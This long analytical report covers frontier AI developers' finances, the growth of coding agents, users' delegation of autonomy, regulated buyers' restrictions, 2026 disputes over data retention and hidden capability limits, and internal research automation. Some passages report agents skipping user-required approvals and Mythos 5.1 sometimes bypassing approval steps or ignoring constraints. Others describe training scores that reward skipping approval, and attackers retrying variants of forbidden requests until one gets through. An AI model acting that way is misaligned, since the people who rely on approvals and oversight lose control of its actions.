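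If OpenAI raised all of that cash by selling shares at its current valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would have to sell about 22% of the company. Without the shortfall, its revenue would be 12.5% higher, and if its valuation were also 12.5% higher, it would have to sell only about 20%. Existing shareholders would bear the difference, and OpenAI's researchers would lose computing only if new investors refused to pay or management refused to give up the extra shares. But OpenAI has to seek money from investors soon and often. It has put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times, so for now it must keep raising money privately.

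### What happened when computing ran short and growth slowed

Anthropic's third quarter provides a test because computing was scarce while sales growth was slowing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If slower sales growth quickly reduced research, the computing left after serving customers should have stopped growing.

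Spending on computing for purposes other than serving customers appears to have grown a great deal. Sacra's figures imply that the total computing bill rose from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, or 78%. If serving customers cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, new sales would explain only about $0.8 billion of the increase. Other spending could have stayed level only if that cost had more than doubled, to about 35 cents. Higher prices for short-term computing account for some of the rise, so the number of chips available to researchers grew more slowly than the spending.

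These totals show that Anthropic accepted an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on short-term computing, when it could have bought less computing. They can't show whether it limited what individual customers or researchers could run. In the week between its first filing and the amendment, its commitment to Google's cloud also rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. Anthropic may have negotiated that increase before it knew how the quarter would end, so the increase is weaker evidence than the computing bill.

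OpenAI also raised its computing plans between February and July, around the same time as its growth slowed. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes that quarter's results as a rebound from the slower growth. Neither company had a long period of falling revenue, though, so these episodes are weak evidence of how a developer would behave in one.

Both companies have good reason to protect research when sales disappoint. Azhar calculates that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so cutting research would soon reduce sales further. Mowshowitz reads the filing as describing a company that plans to use AI to improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Managers who believe this would probably cut other spending before they took computing away from research agents.

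### Which effect matters, and for whom

The evidence suggests that lost sales would not reduce Anthropic's computing for internal agents through the end of 2027. They would more likely free computing that customers would have used, though this would probably equal only a few per cent of research computing. From 2028, the effect of lost sales on the cost of raising capital could become more important, because Anthropic will need new money for any computing beyond its existing contracts. Those contracts would still keep a large supply of chips available unless the company fell into financial trouble or sublet the chips.

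The cost-of-capital effect would reach OpenAI sooner, perhaps at its next funding round. But less money is at stake, and an investor worried about OpenAI's losses has larger causes to consider than banks' caution. Google and Meta have other income, so neither effect should greatly reduce computing for their internal agents unless the parent company loses confidence in AI altogether.

A developer would be most likely to cut its internal agents quickly if it sold mainly to regulated buyers, had little cash and rented its computing month by month. Lost sales would reduce its budget almost at once, and it could return the unused chips before its researchers could use them.

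## How business spending on coding agents rewards autonomy

Businesses are much less cautious about agents that write software than about agents that move money. They have been rapidly buying coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and they pay more when they let those agents do more.

### How a coding agent works

A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug that makes a payment page show the wrong currency. The agent searches the repository, the collection of files that make up a software project, and reads the ones that seem relevant. It plans a change, edits the files and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, revises its edits and tries again. Once the tests pass, it submits the change for review, and a person usually decides whether to add it to the main version of the software.

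At each step the model produces only text, which the software around it turns into an action such as opening a file. The software then sends the result back to the model along with the history of the task so far. The customer pays for both the text sent to the model and the text it produces. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

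The cost of a run rises faster than the number of steps because the history keeps growing. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500. Suppose the developer also charges a tenth of the normal price for text the model has already processed. At Opus 5's prices, a run of ten steps would cost about $0.44 and a run of a hundred steps about $8.20, which is nearly 19 times as much. Agents can weaken this effect by summarising their history, and developers can limit how much text the model takes in. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that OpenAI cut Codex's limit from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 in July 2026 after the larger limit caused unexpected billing problems.

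An agent uses no paid processing while it waits for a person's approval, though asking for approval doesn't make the step itself any cheaper. Autonomy raises spending mainly because it lets an employee get through more steps in a day and run several agents at once.

Usage data fit this account. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, in which Claude took an average of about ten actions per user instruction. The average was about eight when users kept most decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when they left most of the planning to Claude. Users who hand over the planning may bring bigger tasks, so autonomy may not explain the whole difference.

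### The growth of Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code became generally available in May 2025. Anthropic said in a funding announcement in February 2026 that the product's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than half of it from enterprise use. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) gives the later revenue figures, though those for July and August are estimates by the data firm TickerTrends. OpenAI's regular announcements about Codex give user numbers instead of revenue.

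| 2026 | Claude Code, annualised revenue | Codex, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| February | over $2.5 billion | under 1 million |
| End of March | over $6 billion | – |
| End of April | over $10 billion | – |
| June | over $14 billion | over 5 million |
| July | about $14.3 billion | 8 million |
| August | about $15.1 billion | about 20 million |

The July figure for Codex includes ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, and the August figure probably does too. OpenAI also merged the Codex app into its ChatGPT desktop app in July, so some new users may have been trying an agent that had just appeared in software they already had. Even before the merger, about 20% of Codex users were not software developers, and this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

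Claude Code supplied about 18% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in February and about 22% in July. Coding as a whole supplies more, because other companies' coding tools also run on Claude. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's API. This figure measures actions rather than spending, and coding tasks involve unusually many actions.

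At least part of the levelling-off in July was probably due to competition rather than businesses having all the coding agents they wanted. In the four weeks to 10 August, Claude Code grew 5.2% while Codex grew 20.8%. 董 reports that Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50% within hours of OpenAI announcing that it had reached 7 million users. In November OpenAI was still promoting Codex to win business customers from Anthropic (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026)).

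### What a heavy user is worth

Anthropic's filing shows that Claude Enterprise users without Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5% of users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, according to 极客公园, or up to $1,500 a month. If a bank gave Claude Code to 1,000 programmers and they followed this pattern, the bank would pay Anthropic about as much for the 50 heaviest users as for 1,000 office workers without Claude Code. In the earlier example, $1,500 would buy about nine 100-step runs every working day.

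This comparison exaggerates the effect of having Claude Code because it sets the heaviest users of one product against the average user of another. The typical programmer with Claude Code may spend far less than $1,500. Heavy spending also doesn't prove autonomy, since a programmer could run up a large bill while approving every step, although that would require many approvals.

Even so, the figures explain why developers want customers to delegate more work. Willison argues in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that coding agents gave both companies a product that businesses would pay for at full usage prices. ChatGPT was far more popular, but few of its users paid. Anthropic's net revenue retention was also about 900% at the end of September, meaning that existing customers were paying about nine times what they had paid a year earlier. Lorica (2026) points out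 in *Anthropic's IPO* that many of those customers started small.

Falling prices make developers more dependent on this expansion. According to Anthropic's filing, a task costs about 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5 (Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Anthropic's revenue from customers who switched would fall unless they ran about 67% more tasks, or longer ones. They may well do so. The analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that in July, customers of the web software company Vercel used 59% more tokens and spent 37% more, although the average price had fallen 13.6%.

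A developer can therefore earn more by training models to finish longer tasks without help. The same training makes a model more useful for the developer's own research engineering, much of which is programming, such as preparing data, writing experiments and diagnosing failed training runs. Anthropic says in its filing that it sells customers the same building blocks it uses for its own applications, and almost all of OpenAI's staff use Codex. A cautious bank's spending on coding agents can thus help pay for a model that later does AI research with far fewer restrictions.

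### How much autonomy users grant

In Anthropic's data, Claude Code typically ran for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But the longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from the software-analytics firm's client companies. It reports that in spring 2026 the median run lasted one minute and the longest 0.1% lasted at least 94 minutes. In 83% of these long runs, a person was active for less than a third of the time. The long runs produced about 20 times as many saved code changes as ordinary runs, but lasted roughly 90 times as long as the median run. Some of that time was spent waiting, and one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated testing and release process to finish. Run length is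 therefore a poor guide to how much processing a customer buys.

It isn't clear whether better models lengthen runs. Jellyfish Research concludes that they do, because the longest runs rose above 150 minutes soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. But the longest runs then settled near 90 minutes, within the previous model's range. In Anthropic's own data, the longest runs grew smoothly longer across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust also mattered.

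Data on approval settings support the same conclusion. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can turn this off. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users interrupt only when they notice something, so the data don't capture the mistakes they missed.

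Codex users are delegating larger tasks too. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and other researchers from OpenAI and universities. The study also found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

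In the typical Claude Code session, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A user who approves actions automatically may therefore have given up less control than the setting implies.

Agents can also skip approvals that users have asked for. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of five commercial agents, describes a case in which the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval". A second model can approve actions on the user's behalf, so users who choose human approval don't always get it. This would be a serious problem for a bank that has told its regulator that a person approves each action.

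### What regulated firms allow

Regulated firms buy coding agents even while they restrict other kinds, as the Bank of England and FCA survey showed. Allianz does both under one partnership with Anthropic, which gave employees access to Claude Code and also covers the claims agents that hand sensitive cases to staff.

The most likely reason for the difference is that coding mistakes are easier to undo. A coding agent works on a copy of the software, and the bank can throw away a bad change before it affects any customer. The bank can't undo a payment so easily, and a manager may be personally liable for a wrong decision about a customer. Tests also catch many programming errors automatically, but no equivalent test can check whether a bank treated a borrower fairly.

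This protection depends on the review, because the software that a coding agent edits may later make payments that the bank won't let an agent make. A flaw that passed review could do a lot of damage. Banks do seem to limit their coding agents' autonomy. Only two firms in the British survey had agents of any kind that acted largely without people, so at nearly all the others coding agents must be following set rules, waiting for approval or only making suggestions.

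A firm can let an agent do some steps of a task on its own and require approval for others. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before submitting a job to run and before changing files elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a change could alter the agent's own permissions. A bank could use similar rules to let an agent edit and test code freely but require a person's approval before the code reaches live systems.

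Some products make this harder. Codex users can have a model review the agent's requests automatically, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that they couldn't turn this on for only some tools. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that commercial agents often force users to choose between burdensome manual approval and automatic decisions with little transparency. A cautious buyer that must choose one setting for everything will probably choose manual approval, and its programmers will then get much less work out of the agent.

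A bank's caution costs the developer little revenue if a person approves only the finished change, but much more if the agent has to wait for approval of every command. Some regulated firms may also be avoiding coding agents altogether. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) reports that Codex still made errors on complex tasks and that strictly regulated industries demanded more reliability, which affected its expansion in those industries. The article names no firms, so it is weak evidence of how common this is.

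### Budgets, returns and review

Some customers have spent more on coding agents than they intended. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, and Rolfes cites Uber as a company shocked by its bill. These accounts are second-hand, but they explain why finance departments want spending caps. A few months earlier, the fashion was to encourage spending. An entrepreneur quoted in Noahpinion's *How much more software do we really need?* had ordered employees to "spend their salary in tokens".

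Budget caps weaken the incentive to sell more processing, but not necessarily the incentive to build autonomous agents. A customer with a fixed budget wants each task done cheaply, and an agent that finishes on its first attempt costs less than one that needs three attempts and a programmer's help. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that economics will drive innovation more than functionality will. If that leads developers to make agents that waste fewer steps, those agents will also be cheaper to run in the developers' own research.

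Businesses get uneven returns from coding agents. By Anthropic's strictest measure, which requires firm evidence such as passing tests, people in software jobs succeeded in about 30% of their Claude Code sessions. They succeeded at least partly in 89% of the sessions that produced code. Much useful work leaves no firm evidence, so the true success rate probably lies between those figures. Businesses pay for unsuccessful sessions too, so they have reason to ask what they got from them.

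Review may be the tighter limit, especially for regulated buyers. In Jellyfish Research's data, long runs with little supervision produced about 11,800 net new lines of code on average, roughly 11 times as many as closely supervised runs. A reviewer who could check 400 lines an hour would need about 30 hours to read the code from one such run. A startup might skim the code and rely on tests, but a bank that requires a person to understand every change can't use many runs of this size. Even if agents became more capable, the bank's spending on them would depend on how many reviewers it had.

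Coding may also be a poor guide to what businesses will buy next. Lorica argues that companies often build more software when it becomes cheaper, but an insurer that processes claims faster does not get more claims. Lorica adds that software developers have been unusually enthusiastic about AI. The strong reward for autonomy in coding may therefore not extend to the tasks that regulated firms restrict.

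### Whether developers need the customers

Developers might put as much effort into training coding agents even if nobody bought them. A company that plans to use AI to improve AI, as Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic does, needs good coding agents whatever its customers want. A developer also learns from its own engineers where an agent fails, and it can give the agent access to systems that no customer would let it use.

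The history of Codex suggests that business customers influence how much a developer invests in its coding agents. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 and at first treated it as a research project with far fewer resources than ChatGPT, according to Huxiu. In February 2026 it began a rapid series of upgrades, which Huxiu says were aimed mainly at winning business customers. OpenAI's own engineers could have used a good coding agent in 2025, but their needs alone did not make Codex a priority. However, models improved a great deal over that period, so OpenAI may have invested more because Codex had become worth investing in.

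Customers probably speed up the development of coding agents that developers would have built anyway. Banks' refusal to let agents make payments does little to slow that development, because the same banks pay for coding agents. Cutting that spending would slow it more, but developers would still want the agents for their own research.

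## Whether customers' restrictions change what models are trained to do

Cautious buyers might influence developers even without spending less. If banks want agents that stay within limits, developers could train their models to do so, and the same models would then be more restrained in the developers' own research. How likely this is depends on where the limits are applied.

### Weights, software and contracts

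A bank might not want its agent to make payments without approval. The developer could train the model to ask first. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so the model would tend to ask wherever it ran. The bank could instead put the limit in the software around the model, for example by making its payment system reject anything a manager hasn't approved. The limit could also exist only in a contract, in which the bank promises not to use the model for payments. A payment by the model would then breach the contract, but nothing technical would prevent it.

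Limits in software and contracts don't change the model itself. If a bank doesn't allow the model to make payments, the model can still write an instruction to pay, but the bank's software won't carry it out. The developer can run the same weights with different software and use all of the model's capabilities, and its contract with the bank doesn't restrict its own researchers.

Anthropic sells the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can buy Fable, but its safeguards pass requests for biology research or penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) to weaker models. Vetted organisations can get Mythos, which has looser limits.

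Customers' restrictions also do not apply to a model they never receive. In August 2026 Anthropic was using a model known only as Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

Even a limit trained into a model's weights may not constrain the developer, which can keep a copy of the model from before that training. The training may also change only the model's behaviour and not its abilities, so that a model trained to ask before making a payment is still capable of making one without asking.

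### Larger markets attract more innovation

Economists have a theory of how demand steers invention. In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), Daron Acemoglu models firms that choose between improving technology for one group of workers, such as the skilled, and improving it for another. In simplified form, the reward for improving technology A instead of technology B is:

relative reward = (price of A's output / price of B's output)^k × (users of A / users of B)

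An improvement is more profitable if its output sells for a high price or if many people can use it. These two conditions often conflict, because what a large group produces tends to be cheap. Acemoglu shows that the number of users matters more when two groups of users can easily replace each other. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn later found the effect of market size in medicine (*Market Size in Innovation*, 2004). As the American population aged, more new drugs appeared for the age groups that were growing.

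Applied to AI, the theory predicts that developers will train for whatever large groups of customers want. Suppose a developer has $100 million to divide between training models to finish long tasks alone and training them to work well under human approval. If customers were not cautious, they would spend $8 billion on agents that work alone and $2 billion on agents that work under approval. Suppose also that progress on each priority grows with the square root of the money spent on it, and that the developer's gain from each is that progress multiplied by the size of its market. The developer then gains most by dividing its budget in proportion to the squares of the market sizes, or 16 to 1, which puts about $94 million into training models to work alone.

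If caution moves $2 billion of customers' spending from agents that work alone to restricted agents, the two markets become $6 billion and $4 billion. Training for working alone then gets $69 million, and progress on it falls by 14%. If cautious customers keep the $2 billion instead, that training still gets $90 million, and progress falls by only about 2%. With a fixed training budget, a bank that buys restricted agents therefore redirects training much more than a bank that refuses to buy.

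### One model for every market

The theory fits AI poorly because it assumes that a company can improve one technology without improving another. A drug company can develop a heart medicine without improving its arthritis medicine, but a frontier developer sells much the same general model to banks, startups and programmers. Training that model to notice its own mistakes makes it more useful both when a person must approve its actions and when it works alone.

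In the example, if half of the progress on each priority carries over to the other, the same $2 billion shift in spending has a much smaller effect. The developer's own needs also weaken the effect, as in the last row of the table, where nothing carries over but the developer values agents that work alone for its own research as highly as another $4 billion of sales.

| Assumption | Budget for working alone, without caution | Budget for working alone, with caution | Fall in progress on working alone |
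|---|---|---|---|
| Separate priorities | $94 million | $69 million | 14% |
| Half of progress carries over | $69 million | $57 million | 2.5% |
| Developer also wants the agents itself | $97 million | $86 million | 6% |

These figures are invented, but they show how a large shift in demand can have little effect on what a shared model becomes able to do.

Some customers' wishes conflict. A bank may want an agent to stop and ask often, which would irritate a programmer who has left it to work overnight. A developer could train two models, but it is cheaper to train one that can work either way and add a setting. This is probably why developers implement so many restrictions in software rather than through training.

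If regulated buyers paid much more per task for a dependable agent, developers would have reason to train for dependability even if those buyers ran fewer tasks. But less cautious customers want dependable agents too, so developers might train models in much the same way without regulated buyers.

### What developers train for

Customers' requests have shaped training since before ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected prompts, mostly from users of the company's API. They paid people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained GPT-3 on the results. Evaluators preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3. But these users mainly wanted a model that did what they asked, which is different from wanting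 a more cautious one.

Developers now also train agents in simulated workplaces, called environments, where a model practises a task and a program scores the result. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In environments that imitate business software, models practise the kind of work customers do, but whether they also learn customers' caution depends on the scoring. If the program checks only that the agent paid an invoice, it rewards an agent that skips the approval step. To train for restraint, a developer would have to deduct points for skipping it.

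Scoring also affects whether models guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that ordinary tests encourage guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". For a bank, a wrong answer can be much worse than no answer. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Training with that scoring rule would suit cautious buyers, but it might lower the model's scores on the public tests that developers use to advertise.

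Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1 emphasised completing tasks. It compared models on coding, scientific research, knowledge work, computer use and business workflows, but none of the headline results measured whether models ask for permission. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on the business workflows test, up from 17.1% for Fable 5. On a computer use test, it scored 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% under strict scoring. The strict score is probably more relevant to a bank, since a half-finished transfer may be worse than none.

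The finance example Anthropic chose was also about ability. The investment firm Millennium reported that Fable 5.1 had found the cause of a rare crash that the firm's engineers had failed to explain for years. A firm can restrict what an agent does and still choose the supplier with the most capable model.

None of this shows how much customers influence training, because developers also want capable, reliable models for their own work. Two disputes in 2026 are more informative because in each, customers or other users objected to something specific and Anthropic responded.

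### The dispute over data retention

Businesses with confidential information often buy AI under "zero data retention", an agreement that the developer won't store their prompts or the model's answers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners, and required that prompts and answers for both models be stored for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that this rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

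The rule was a safety measure. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might submit hundreds of versions of a forbidden request until one gets through, and a filter that discards each request after checking it could miss the pattern. Anthropic's staff could read conversations only if the system had flagged them or the customer had asked in writing, and the company logged each access. Anthropic had been considering the issue for months, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* refers to an internal report, dated 29 March, on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards.

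Some customers reacted immediately. On 10 June Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule. Many other businesses declined to use the model, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, withheld its verified tests to avoid exposing its private questions.

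Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, writes that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, partly because of European data protection law. This claim is probably too broad, since the law doesn't ban all storage by suppliers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more ordinary obstacles. A firm that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts, and rules may limit who can see certain records.

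In a risk report on 14 August, Anthropic called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, but acknowledged that it would be unpopular and could hurt the company's business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Five days later, OpenAI said it was testing a system to detect misuse across many requests without storing customers' data in a form it could read. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal. The next day, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described a similar plan, The Stack reported.

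Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, alongside Fable 5.1 at the end of August. Customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan it for signs of serious misuse and send any alerts to the customer's staff. More than 100 customers helped with the design, and Anthropic held discussions with every American bank that regulators consider systemically important. OpenAI's announcement may have affected the timing, but Anthropic is very unlikely to have consulted that many companies in the less than two weeks between the two announcements.

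Willing's headline overstates the retreat. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day storage as the default. Eligible customers could temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention until the new system was ready for them. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that this system was in public beta by 24 November.

Regulated buyers pushed against this safety measure because they didn't want another company holding their data and deciding who could read it. Anthropic says they generally understood the value of monitoring itself and wanted help monitoring their own agents. Their objection was a form of caution, but they feared a leak of confidential information, whereas Anthropic was trying to stop someone from using its model in an attack.

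The compromise may have weakened protection against attacks. Just over two weeks after calling retention essential, Anthropic offered some customers a period without it, although its filters still checked their requests as they arrived. The permanent system also relies on customers to act on alerts. A bank will want to know if a thief is using its account, but a company whose managers are misusing the model may ignore the warning. Attacks spread across several companies could also be harder to detect if each company holds its own data, depending on how the scanning works. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it works when they announced their systems.

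The dispute also shows that regulated buyers have bargaining power. Mowshowitz lists data retention, models that users disliked and stronger competition as likely reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter. Within about 12 weeks, Anthropic redesigned a safeguard it had considered worth losing business over. But the buyers used that power to change who held the data, and Anthropic says that none of the new options changes how its models behave.

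### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 came with another controversial restriction. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic said that it would make Fable less effective at helping people build frontier language models. The passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, gives examples such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Anthropic said that recent models could accelerate their own development. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The new restriction enforced that limit through software, because Anthropic wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break the terms.

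Anthropic did not plan to tell users when the limit applied. Fable openly passes dangerous biology and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, but it would answer AI research requests itself, less well than it could. Anthropic listed several ways to do this, including rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, and training a small set of extra weights. The extra weights are hard to classify as a change to the model or to the software around it, but a developer could still attach them for customers and leave them off for its own staff.

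Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, most of it from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash from AI researchers, developers and policy experts within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access covertly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

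The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but it did not remove them. Flagged requests would go openly to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had hidden the limits to release Fable quickly, because visible safeguards take longer to build when people can probe them for weaknesses. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the limits.

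This dispute is weak evidence about regulated buyers. Goldman names no bank, insurer or hospital among the critics, and few such organizations design AI chips. Regulated buyers do have an interest in the outcome, because a bank can't properly test a model that sometimes gives worse answers without warning. But the critics wanted openness and, in many cases, more help with AI research, and neither demand would lead Anthropic to train a less capable model.

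Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was restricting other people's frontier research while continuing to use its best model for its own. He argued that a company with the leading model that wanted to slow AI's self-improvement should bar itself from using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Howard himself doesn't want to slow self-improvement, and Anthropic could reply that it trusts its own precautions more than those of rivals that break its terms. Still, the case shows that a developer can restrict what customers do with a model without restricting itself. Two months later, Anthropic was using Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, heavily in-house.

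### Abilities, behaviour and packaging

Customer feedback most clearly changes a model's price, its terms and the software around it. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to complaints about price, data retention and safeguards, and addressed all three without having to retrain the model. It reduced false alarms in cybersecurity by 60%, partly by letting customers search for software vulnerabilities, which its filters had blocked. It also charged 75% less for text that the model had already processed. That should make long-running agents cheaper to operate, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Anthropic estimates savings of up to 45% on highly agentic work.

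Customers' feedback may also affect how models behave, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than Mythos 5 to ignore explicit constraints while pursuing a user's goal. A bank would value that improvement, and Anthropic's researchers would benefit too because it is built into the model. But Anthropic reported the improvement as a finding from its alignment tests and did not present it as a response to customers. The company also has its own reasons to want agents that obey its staff, and its researchers may give more work to an agent that respects limits.

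Mythos 5.1 still sometimes bypassed approval steps, so a cautious bank has good reason not to rely on training alone. A payment system that rejects unapproved transfers will block them even if an agent ignores its instructions. A bank that relies more on such controls has less need for the developer to change the model.

Customers mostly push developers to make models more capable. They reward them for coding agents that finish longer tasks, and a regulated buyer that wants less autonomy can restrict a capable model more easily than it can persuade a developer to train a weaker one. Neither of the 2026 disputes led Anthropic to make its underlying model less capable. A regulated buyer would have more influence over training if it tested models with the external controls switched off and refused to buy those that ignored instructions. Developers would then have to improve the model itself,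 which would also improve their own agents unless they kept a separate version for internal use.

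## How developers use agents in their own research

Frontier developers can use agents in their own research without waiting for anyone to buy them. Research automation, the use of AI agents to do AI research and development, grew quickly at Anthropic and OpenAI during 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides research automation into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. Agents now write most of the code and do much of the reviewing, but people still make the most important decisions.

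Experts have disagreed about how much this matters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) described some observers who expected fully automated research and others who saw agents as a mundane extension of existing tools. Figures published since then make the mundane view harder to defend, but many of them measure agents' activity, which is a poor measure of how much they speed up research.

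### Doing the work

In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, so if that number held day and night, the agents ran for 90,000 agent-workdays every 24 hours. This count measures only running time, so an hour spent renaming files adds as much as an hour spent debugging a training run.

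Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code merged into the main version of the company's software at more than 80% in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025, and by November 2026 it was above 90%. But if an engineer spends a day working out what a program should do and Claude then writes it in a minute, Claude is still credited with all the code.

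The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, explains that a modest speed-up in coding could account for the increase if more code is very useful to research. If more code adds little, coding must have become at least 23 times faster, and researchers would have moved the time they saved to work that agents speed up less.

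OpenAI measures its researchers' use of agents by how long the agents run. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. By November, the ratio of agent time to human time had reached 5.7.

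The ratio includes subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task, so one researcher who starts one agent can add many agents to the total. Running time may also include a lot of waiting. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If OpenAI's agents waited as much and its measure included that time, 5.7 agent-workdays would contain about 1.1 workdays of activity.

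OpenAI also reports what its researchers' usage would cost at the prices it charges customers. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of processing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, which may explain part of the gap. The figures also don't measure useful work, since an agent that kept failing could use $7,000 of processing.

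Tests with a fixed goal are better evidence of what agents can do. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But Anthropic chose the goal and the scoring method in advance, and much of research is finding a goal worth pursuing.

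Agents also seem to be replacing help from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Activity also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. OpenAI says it knows of no other human-run channel that took up those questions.

### Reviewing the work

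Developers use agents to check the quality of other agents' work and to detect misbehavior by those agents. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents if it had reviewed every change.

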